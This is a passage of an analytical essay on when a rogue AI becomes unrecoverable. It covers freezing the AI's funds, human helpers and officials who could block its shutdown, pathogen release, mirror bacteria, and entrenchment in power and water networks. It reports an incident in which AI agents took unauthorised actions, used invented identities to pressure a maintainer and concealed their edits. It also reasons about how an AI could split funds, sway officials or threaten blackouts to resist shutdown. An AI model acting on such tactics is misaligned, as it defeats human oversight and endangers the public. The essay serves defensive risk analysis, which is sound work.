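These shares cover only the cases the team took on, which probably overrepresent victims who reported quickly. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime that year, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, an association for older Americans. The frozen money amounts to about 3 percent of that.

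To see what such rates would do to an AI that pays its own way, suppose each copy earns $w$ a day, its machine costs $c$ a day, and defenders freeze a share $f$ of its earnings. The copy can keep paying as long as

$$(1-f)\,w \ge c, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w}{c} \ge \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If defenders freeze 58 percent of a copy's income, it has to earn about 2.4 times the cost of its machine to pay for it. If they freeze 3 percent, it only has to earn slightly more than its costs. To stop an AI that earns ten times its costs, they would have to freeze 90 percent. The 3 percent rate is therefore the relevant one, unless investigators can identify most of the AI's income as belonging to it.

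Freezing an account can help recover later payments to it. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an elderly house buyer in Missouri. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked with the sending bank, which recalled the payment. An AI could make its money harder to freeze by splitting it among many accounts. When criminals take over a victim's account, the FBI sees 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks.

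Companies that issue the big stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can block any address that holds their tokens. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, said in April 2026 that it had frozen more than $4.4 billion, working with over 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported that a unit Tether runs with two partners had traced and frozen money within 24 hours in some emergencies. Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has blocked, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal.

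Sometimes the freeze comes too late. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied freezes of more than $1.5 billion in USDT and its rival USDC on the Ethereum network from November 2017 to August 2025. At least 7.3 percent of the blocked USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the blocked USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These figures count addresses, so they don't measure how much money got away.

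Defenders also have to know which addresses to block. Batycka's *Tether freeze unit T3 FCU passes $450M mark* reports that the unit Tether runs with its partners had frozen $450 million since 2024, while one of those partners, TRM Labs, put illicit crypto flows at $158 billion in 2025 alone. The comparison understates the total effect of freezes because the unit handles only one token, but the gap is huge. Decentralised currencies such as Bitcoin have no issuer that can block an address, though investigators can still follow payments on the public ledger and freeze the money when it reaches a bank or a regulated exchange.

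### Criminal groups that came back

Freezing is only useful if the group can't easily rebuild, and the record of police operations against online crime is discouraging. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied websites that charge a few dollars a month to knock other people's services offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest such sites. More than half came back, typically within a day. Police seized 13 more in May 2023, and all of those returned, typically within two days.

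The revived sites had lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, and some operators left the business. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first operation, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most.

Larger criminal services have recovered too. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments disrupted Lumma, a password-stealing program that had infected nearly 400,000 computers in the previous two months, according to SecurityWeek. Statistics cited in heise online's *Comeback of Lumma and NoName057(16)* show its activity falling close to zero after the operation and returning to its earlier level in July, by which time its operators had spread their servers over more providers, some of them in Russia. Paganini (2026), in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*, described another surge the following February. DanaBot, a banking malware service, took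 six months to return, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Police have had to continue the campaign that took DanaBot down, and Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) announced a further round in June 2026.

Police mostly seized servers and web addresses in these operations, while enough people who knew how to rebuild stayed free. A rogue AI would always be in that position, because nobody can arrest it and its weights contain what it needs to start again. It also wouldn't quit for fear of prison, as some of the website operators apparently did. But losing its income would hurt an AI more, because a large model needs expensive chips, whereas those websites can restart on almost any cheap server. When PayPal closed the attack-for-hire sites' accounts in 2017, their revenue dropped sharply and they switched to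 crypto.

Holding money is a weak candidate for the point of no return because defenders can keep freezing accounts for as long as the AI keeps opening them, and each freeze limits how many machines it can rent. But freezing accounts doesn't recover money the AI has already spent on chips in a country that won't cooperate, or on building a loyal group of people. Defenders would need other ways to deal with those.

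### How well AI persuades people

The best available evidence on how easily an AI could win people over comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers from Oxford, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

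The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved people's views 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI keep its messages as short as a human's and write them as slowly, which suggests that its advantage comes from how much information it can deliver.

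The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour plus prizes. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

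Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

For a rogue AI, this means one conversation can get people to do something now but probably won't make them loyal. The experiments may understate the danger, since an AI could easily talk to the same person every day. The results are also averages, and an AI that talks to a million people needs only a few to become devoted. But helping a fugitive AI is very different from giving pennies to a well-known charity, and nobody has tested whether an AI can persuade people to do it.

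### When the target refused

A real incident the following month went worse for the AI. It happened during a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

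In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

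The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI stopped every run on 28 July, within an hour of the first alert. Its investigators found no resulting harm and gave several reasons for caution. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, and the investigators can't yet tell whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real. They also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

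The maintainer had advantages that most targets would lack. Suspicion is useful when reviewing strangers' code, and the maintainer could inspect what the agent wanted approved. The participants in the persuasion experiments had no such reason to be wary. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied to them.

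### Who stays once they know the truth

People might help a rogue AI because it has deceived, paid or threatened them, or because they are on its side. Defenders need to respond differently in each case.

Deceived helpers are the easiest to win back, if someone finds them. In the Missouri fraud, the owner of the account that received the money was the victim of another scam, following the scammer's instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI also contacts people who are losing money to fake crypto investments. It warned 3,780 of them in 2025, of whom 78 percent didn't know they were being deceived, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. The FBI doesn't say how many people ignored the warnings, and a rogue AI could respond to each warning with a new lie.

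Paid helpers would care less about learning that they work for an AI. People who take jobs on RentAHuman already know that an AI may be the customer. They would stop if the pay stopped or if the work became risky. British police once spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that attack-for-hire sites are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Defenders might deter casual helpers in the same way, but they would have to keep paying for the advertisements.

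Coerced helpers may carry on even if they know the truth. Some scam centres in Southeast Asia run on forced labour, and telling those workers that they are defrauding people doesn't stop them, because they can't leave. An official blackmailed by an AI is in a similar position. Such a helper needs protection from the threat, and perhaps a promise of leniency, before telling them the truth is of any use.

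Committed helpers know what they are helping. Many of them might break no law. Customers won back GPT-4o simply by complaining, for example. If a rogue AI had supporters like that, defenders would have to persuade them to stop while the AI argued the other side.

### When helpers can block a response

One argument is that human support for a rogue AI is reversible while it is small and becomes irreversible only when the helpers can block a response. Under the definition, blocking reduces the actions defenders can take or adds days to the time they need. In the hypothetical case where defenders had one day to spare because they had agreed on the decision beforehand, objections that delayed them by two days would make them one day late.

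How many helpers that takes depends on how a government or company makes decisions. Suppose that eleven officials have to approve a shutdown, and that an AI has a 5 percent chance of winning over each of them, independently of the others. If all eleven must agree, the chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%.$$

If a majority is enough, the AI needs six of the eleven officials, and its chance is about six in a million. Real officials' decisions are not independent, since one good argument could convince several of them at once, and an AI would choose its targets carefully. A few helpers in the right positions could matter more than thousands of people running errands. An official who sincerely believes that the shutdown is a mistake delays it just as much as a corrupt one.

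The earlier comparison of escaped AIs to insurgents and hackers, whose dispersed networks governments rarely eliminate, implies instead that a rogue AI with scattered supporters is already beyond recovery, even if none of them holds office. The police operations support the claim that such networks are rarely eliminated, since the attack-for-hire sites have survived a decade of takedowns. But the sites have never prevented the next takedown, and the authorities remain in charge. Persistent helpers, like dormant copies, are therefore a point of no return only if defenders insist on eliminating every copy of the AI.

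The criminal networks that survive best often have a country to operate from, which strengthens the case for treating the ability to block a response as the real threshold. The FBI and Indian investigators have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations against fraudulent call centres since 2022. For the worst scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Burma, part of the American response is to cut off the scammers' access to US internet providers and social media accounts. A government might shelter a rogue AI because it profits from the AI or hopes to control it. It could then block the response on its own territory without the AI having to persuade any foreign officials. The government could change its mind, so the block might not be permanent, but other countries would have to bargain with it while the AI kept running.

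## Releasing a pathogen

Nobody can take back the release of a pathogen. Defenders can close a rogue AI's accounts, and even an AI that has copied itself around the world can lose its machines, but a pathogen would keep spreading even if defenders deleted every copy of the AI that released it. That makes release an obvious candidate for the point of no return.

A pathogen's release can't be undone, but the definition depends on whether people can still recover, and the release alone doesn't settle that. SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and North America in the first half of 2003. The paper *Avian Influenza* reports that SARS killed fewer than 800 people and contrasts it with the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 40 to 50 million.

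Many deaths can still be prevented after a pathogen has reached every continent. COVID-19 vaccination outside trials began on 8 December 2020, when the virus had been spreading for about a year. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths over the following year, based on official death counts. Official counts miss many deaths. Using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, the researchers estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of a potential 31.4 million deaths (Health Policy Watch, *COVID-19 Vaccines Saved Almost 20 Million Lives in a Year*).

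A release would also make the AI itself harder to fight. Investigators and engineers would fall ill or stay home to look after relatives, which would slow each step of the response. The two-day cloud shutdown from the invented case would do far more harm if hospitals and vaccine researchers were relying on the machines. A release can therefore reduce the number of actions defenders are willing to take, even if people could survive the outbreak.

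### Spread before symptoms

How much can still be saved depends on how fast the pathogen spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, how soon anyone notices it, and how soon protection arrives.

SARS was easy to contain mainly because people weren't contagious until they had recognisable symptoms, so doctors could find those spreading it by looking for sick people. People with influenza become contagious earlier, so isolating the sick is less effective.

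A short calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that health workers isolate every infected person the moment symptoms appear, and that the isolation is perfect. The only infections left are the ones people cause before their symptoms start. If $R_0$ is the reproduction number at the beginning of the outbreak and $\theta$ is the share of infections that people cause before symptoms, the outbreak shrinks when

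$$\theta R_0 < 1.$$

A study of 40 pairs of people, one of whom had infected the other, estimated that between one-third and one-half of COVID-19 transmission came from people without symptoms ($\theta$), according to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*. With an $R_0$ of 2.5, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would leave between 0.83 and 1.25 new infections per case, so it might not have been enough to stop the spread.

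In practice, isolation is late and incomplete, which makes the condition much stricter. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early COVID-19 models, describes one in which tracing contacts and isolating cases stopped an outbreak with $R_0$ above 2.5 only if less than 1 percent of transmission happened before symptoms.

Testing people who feel well can fill part of the gap, but most of them are not infected, so they use up tests and delay results for those who are. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* models this delay and finds that outbreaks generally become harder to control as the contagious period before symptoms gets longer. It suggests this may be why SARS was much easier to control than COVID-19.

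The share $\theta$ also changes with the response to an outbreak. When health workers get better at isolating the sick, a larger share of the remaining infections comes from people without symptoms. A figure measured in the middle of a pandemic therefore isn't enough to determine whether officials could have stopped the outbreak at the start.

Border checks can delay outbreaks in places the pathogen hasn't reached. In two early COVID-19 models, screening travellers on departure and arrival would catch only 34 to 54 percent of cases. In a third, screening combined with health advice to travellers could delay a local outbreak by 83 days or more if fewer than one infected traveller arrived each week. A delay that long would be very useful if people used it to prepare.

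### Noticed on day 20 or on day 60

Early in an outbreak, infections grow roughly exponentially. If $N_0$ people catch the pathogen on day 0 and the total doubles every $d$ days, the total on day $t$ is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical outbreak starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every five days. The total reaches 1,600 by day 20, after four doublings, and 409,600 by day 60, after twelve. The extra 40 days multiply the outbreak by 256. The table also shows a faster and a slower pathogen, each starting with 100 infections.

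| Doubling time | Infections by day 20 | Infections by day 60 | Growth from day 20 to day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10,200 | 105 million | about 10,000 times |
| 5 days | 1,600 | 410,000 | 256 times |
| 10 days | 400 | 6,400 | 16 times |

The formula assumes that nobody changes their behaviour and that the pathogen never runs short of people to infect. The 105 million figure is too high, because people would notice the outbreak long before it grew that large and start to avoid each other.

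If the pathogen's cases double every five days, tracing the outbreak person by person would probably be possible on day 20 but not on day 60. If each infected person had ten close contacts, health workers would have to reach 16,000 people on day 20 and about four million on day 60.

Response time includes the time officials need to understand an outbreak, decide and act after they notice it. Suppose these steps take ten days for the outbreak that doubles every five days. Infections would reach 6,400 before anything slows the spread if officials notice on day 20, and 1.6 million if they notice on day 60.

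### How early anyone would notice

Doctors tend to notice a new disease when enough people with unusual symptoms turn up at hospitals. Two newer methods could give earlier warning. Laboratories can test sewage for genetic material shed by infected people, including those who feel well or never see a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody knew to look for.

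Both methods work, but nobody has built them into a dependable warning system. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists them among the methods that could shorten the time between a biological anomaly and a coordinated response. But it judges that detection is still too reactive for biological threats involving AI, because public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

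Recent outbreaks support that judgement. In its yearly report, published in January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, an independent body that tracks readiness, said that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola, Marburg and measles, showed persistent weaknesses in early detection and coordination (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026). Doctors already knew all of these diseases, and a new pathogen would probably take longer to identify.

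*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the United States needed most. They disagreed about whether AI multiplies existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous groups. Better surveillance is useful whichever side is right, which may partly explain why they ranked it first.

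A later RAND report, from August 2026, proposed nine strategies against people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies develop safeguards. A rogue AI would be a harder opponent than the people in these studies, but sewage monitoring for outbreaks works the same way whoever causes them.

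### A vaccine in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what meeting it would have achieved. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, commissioned the research. Scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the first vaccination outside a trial came 333 days later. If vaccines had been available by April 2020, 8.3 million more people would have survived to the end of 2021, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*.

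Gains of days or weeks matter too. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* modelled COVID-19 vaccination in Rio de Janeiro, where more than 28,000 people had already died when it began. Starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25 percent faster could have prevented about 15,000 deaths. With a 30-day head start, the number rose to almost 32,000, or 45 percent of the deaths expected after vaccination began.

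The 100 days start when someone recognises the threat, so any delay in noticing it adds to the total time. In the invented outbreak with a five-day doubling time, officials who notice on day 20 and meet the goal have a vaccine on day 120. If nothing had slowed the spread, the formula would give 1.7 billion infections by then. Officials who notice on day 60 have a vaccine on day 160, after the formula's total has passed the world's population.

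A vaccine alone can't stop either outbreak in time, so defenders would need something to slow the spread while they wait. If distancing, masks and isolation stretch the doubling time from five days to 20 as soon as officials notice the outbreak, total infections double only five times in the 100 days before the vaccine arrives. Detection on day 20 then leads to about 51,000 infections, and detection on day 60 leads to 13 million. Both totals are far lower than they would be without these measures, but the 40-day delay still makes the outbreak 256 times larger, because the slower growth starts from the size the outbreak has already reached.

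Protective equipment is valuable in that gap because a good mask works without anyone knowing much about the pathogen. Governments can buy masks years in advance, which they can't do with a vaccine against an unknown pathogen. The delay is then the time needed to distribute them. A country without a stockpile has to wait for factories along with everyone else.

IPPS, which checks progress toward the 100-day goal, says many regions still cannot meet it, Health Policy Watch reported in January 2026. Barnsley told the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that better infrastructure and fairer distribution, as well as faster science, will save lives. Of the 8.3 million people in the estimate, 4.8 million lived in poorer countries. IPPS will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders.

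### Why extinction is hard to cause

RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would want to cause extinction, and they did not count a global collapse with survivors.

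The team ruled out the nuclear route. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone, because people are so numerous and scattered. Vermeer argues that even explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The warheads also could not irradiate all the world's farmland. He expects such a war to be cataclysmic but to leave survivors.

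Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, since

$$8.2 \text{ billion} \times 0.0001 = 820{,}000,$$

and he thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The calculation assumes that the pathogen reaches everyone. If 1 percent of people avoided infection, about 82 million of them would survive, a hundred times as many as would survive the disease itself. That is why the team treated isolated communities as the main obstacle. It thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality, but an AI would still have to reach people who had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, and "we cannot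 rule out the possibility".

The team concluded that an AI that only sped up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. This scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, and the team called it "a true extinction threat". But an AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors noticing, and the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental.

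These verdicts treat each route separately. The report adds that a capable adversary might combine methods, and a pathogen would then not have to be as deadly because another attack could target the survivors. It also notes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The figure of 800,000 survivors therefore applies only to one pathogen acting alone, and RAND gives no comparable figure for a combined attack.

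Vermeer concludes that extinction could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. An AI would have to aim for extinction and have several abilities, including the ability to keep operating without people.

An AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed around a thousand people. The Dutch army was already losing, so the bombing was not the whole cause, but it shows how small a share of a population an attacker may have to kill. An AI might also get what it wanted by threatening a release. RAND's study gives good reasons to expect survivors but leaves open whether they would be in charge, which is what matters if the point of no return is defined by whether humans can recover control.

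### Mirror organisms

Mirror organisms, which don't exist, are the best candidate for a release whose outcome is also irreversible. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror organism would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most were sceptical at first that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences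 in people, animals and plants. Many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail against them too. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

They judged countermeasures such as new antibiotics and resistant crops very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread. The main problem is scale. A vaccine campaign against a human disease has to reach only people, while these bacteria would also spread through soils, forests and wild animals. Doctors can treat patients and farmers can plant protected crops, but nobody can treat the world's ecosystems faster than the bacteria spread and evolve.

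Once mirror bacteria are spreading in the wild, the point of no return has passed, since no action gives an acceptable chance of recovery. The last chance to act effectively may come even before release, because accidents happen at the most secure laboratories and built-in safeguards can fail as the bacteria evolve. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with such safeguards, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

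Their analysis is a forecast about organisms that nobody has studied, and they call it uncertain and invite evidence against it. In 2024 they thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Rapid progress in AI could shorten that time, though they didn't estimate by how much. Governments have begun to look at the question. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) records a meeting of experts chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser. In Think Global Health, supporters of a ban argue that scientists' voluntary restraint isn't enough. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined bad actor if the technology became feasible.

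### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Nobody can undo a release, so it matters how much AI already helps people who might attempt one. The best public evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on biology tasks chosen because the skills have both useful and dangerous applications. All of them had internet access, and half also had leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

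Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. But people with AI tended to get further through the steps before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

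People using AI also became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it, and that novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

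The trial is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not give a dramatic boost to untrained people working alone. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and users have had another year of practice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do with better tools built around it.

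The trial also left out much of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants practised the skills as separate tasks. If anything, these omissions make the result overstate the risk from a novice acting alone. For a rogue AI, the main omission makes the result understate the risk, because Hong and colleagues studied untrained people who asked an AI for help, whereas an AI with money could look for helpers who were already trained.

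## Control of power, networks and other critical infrastructure

A rogue AI is entrenched when it is so embedded in systems people depend on that removing it does severe damage. If it controls power grids, water systems or communication networks, defenders may know exactly where it is and how to remove it, yet leave it running because removal would harm everyone who needs electricity or water. By contrast, deleting an AI that has infected people doesn't cure them, but the deletion itself need not hurt anyone.

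An AI could become entrenched in critical infrastructure by breaking in and hiding until it can threaten a blackout, or because people installed it, found that it did the work well, and forgot how to do the work themselves. In either case, the threshold is the point where removing the AI would cause more disruption than society will accept. Where that point lies depends on whether hospitals have generators, whether engineers can still open valves by hand, and whether the government believes the country could get through a week without the internet. Preparation can therefore move the threshold even if the AI's abilities stay the same.

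### Five years inside American networks

The best precedent for a hostile intruder is a human hacking group, Volt Typhoon. American agencies say it works for the Chinese state, though China denies any involvement. In February 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on the group with the NSA and FBI, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*.

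The agencies found the group in the networks of organisations that provide communications, energy, transport and water. In some of those networks it had kept its access for at least five years. It did very little once inside, and its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or a war. In one case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. In another it potentially had access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

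An intrusion into a utility can go unnoticed for months. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, the hacking group Volt Typhoon got into the systems of Littleton's electricity and water department in February 2023, and the utility learned of it only in November, when the FBI called. The hackers had taken information about how the local grid operates but no sensitive customer data. The utility then changed the structure of its network so that this information was no longer useful to them.

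In its instructions for removing the group, CISA assumes that the group controls the whole network. It tells organisations to disconnect from the internet, reset everyone's passwords, check their network equipment for unauthorised changes, and reconnect only when senior leaders are confident in the work. It warns that discoveries along the way may add more steps. CISA also tells organisations to avoid interrupting critical functions when they disconnect, and allows those that can't disconnect to block non-essential traffic instead. A water company whose pumps need the connection therefore can't take the best first step, which is to disconnect.

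None of this is ruinous for one utility, so Volt Typhoon's presence in Littleton was persistent but not entrenched. Removing such a group from a whole country is much harder. In December 2023 the US Justice Department broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group used to disguise its activity. In October 2026 researchers at the telecoms company Lumen reported that the group had begun building a replacement before the takedown and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). The hacking operation ran for three years, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say it affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert,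 ephemeral network*, puts the number of infiltrated critical infrastructure networks in the hundreds.

Numbers like that change what removal means. Suppose an intruder is in 300 networks and each clean-up has a 95 percent chance of getting it out completely. On average 15 networks would still have the intruder afterwards, and the chance that all 300 are clean is

$$0.95^{300} \approx 0.0000002.$$

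Defenders who would accept 15 hidden footholds in minor systems can keep cleaning up compromised machines. If any of the 15 could black out a large city, the defenders have a serious problem, because they don't know which footholds could do it.

A rogue AI might also use its access differently from a government. A government with access to another country's grid has to consider retaliation, and its access is worth more if kept secret. A rogue AI that expects defenders to delete it may have little to lose by causing a blackout, or by threatening one unless it is left alone. Cleaning networks one at a time would warn it, so defenders would want to remove it at once from every network where it could do serious damage, and they would have to find all those networks first.

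There are reasons to doubt that such access would cripple a country. Sulmeyer's RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He traces this to three characteristics that have largely confined them to tactical uses, and he expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A CISA official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* said that actors affiliated with Beijing are embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", but this is a judgement about their intentions. The Volt Typhoon record is good evidence that a skilled intruder can stay hidden for years, but much weaker evidence of how much damage it could do once it acted.

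Testing whether an AI can break into a network is also easier than testing whether it could stay there. The AI Security Institute reported results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April and May 2026 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Such an exercise can measure how far a model gets through a long intrusion, but staying for five years while staff change passwords, replace equipment and occasionally call in investigators takes other skills. METR found that early 2026 agents were much weaker at stealth and strategy than at software work, which is more relevant to staying undetected, although that finding may already be out of date.

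### Dependence that people chose

An AI doesn't have to hide if people want it to run their infrastructure. In a hypothetical example, a regional grid operator buys an AI to balance supply and demand. In the first year, engineers watch every decision and could take over within minutes. The AI makes fewer mistakes than they did, so the operator connects more wind farms and batteries than any human team could coordinate. Ten years later, most of the engineers who ran the old system have retired. Control room staff can still switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout.

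Gruetzemacher calls the general version of this "slow capture", a gradual loss of meaningful control over years as critical sectors come to depend on AI, people lose their skills and oversight weakens. His example is gradual disempowerment, from a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have leverage even between elections.

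As AI takes over people's work, they have less of the leverage that work gave them. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hand over a little more control. These changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer need workers spend their wealth on changing the law. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power, and it may be impossible to identify a day when control was lost.

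One reply is that people would have AI systems to help them. If these systems do what their users ask, a voter could ask one which laws are reducing her influence and how to organise against them, and she might end up with more influence than voters have now. On this view, depending on AIs leads to a loss of control only if the AIs are already working against their users, in which case the problem is hostile AI rather than dependence.

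The reply is strongest in the early years, while votes still count and enough people can do the work that AI does. It gets weaker later, because good advice doesn't restore leverage. A worker who understands why nobody needs her labour still can't gain anything by striking. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would act in time, and their own preferences may keep them from doing so. The customers who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o did not seriously depend on it, but they still made its removal too unpopular to sustain.

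A rough model shows how the price of removal rises. Suppose that switching off an AI means $D$ days without the services it runs, that backups fully cover the first $b$ of those days, and that each remaining day does harm worth $h$. Removal then costs $h(D-b)$. If $h$ grows by a share $g$ every year as people rely on the AI for more, and society will pay at most $W$, the price passes that limit after

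$$t^* = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{W}{h\,(D-b)}\right)}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

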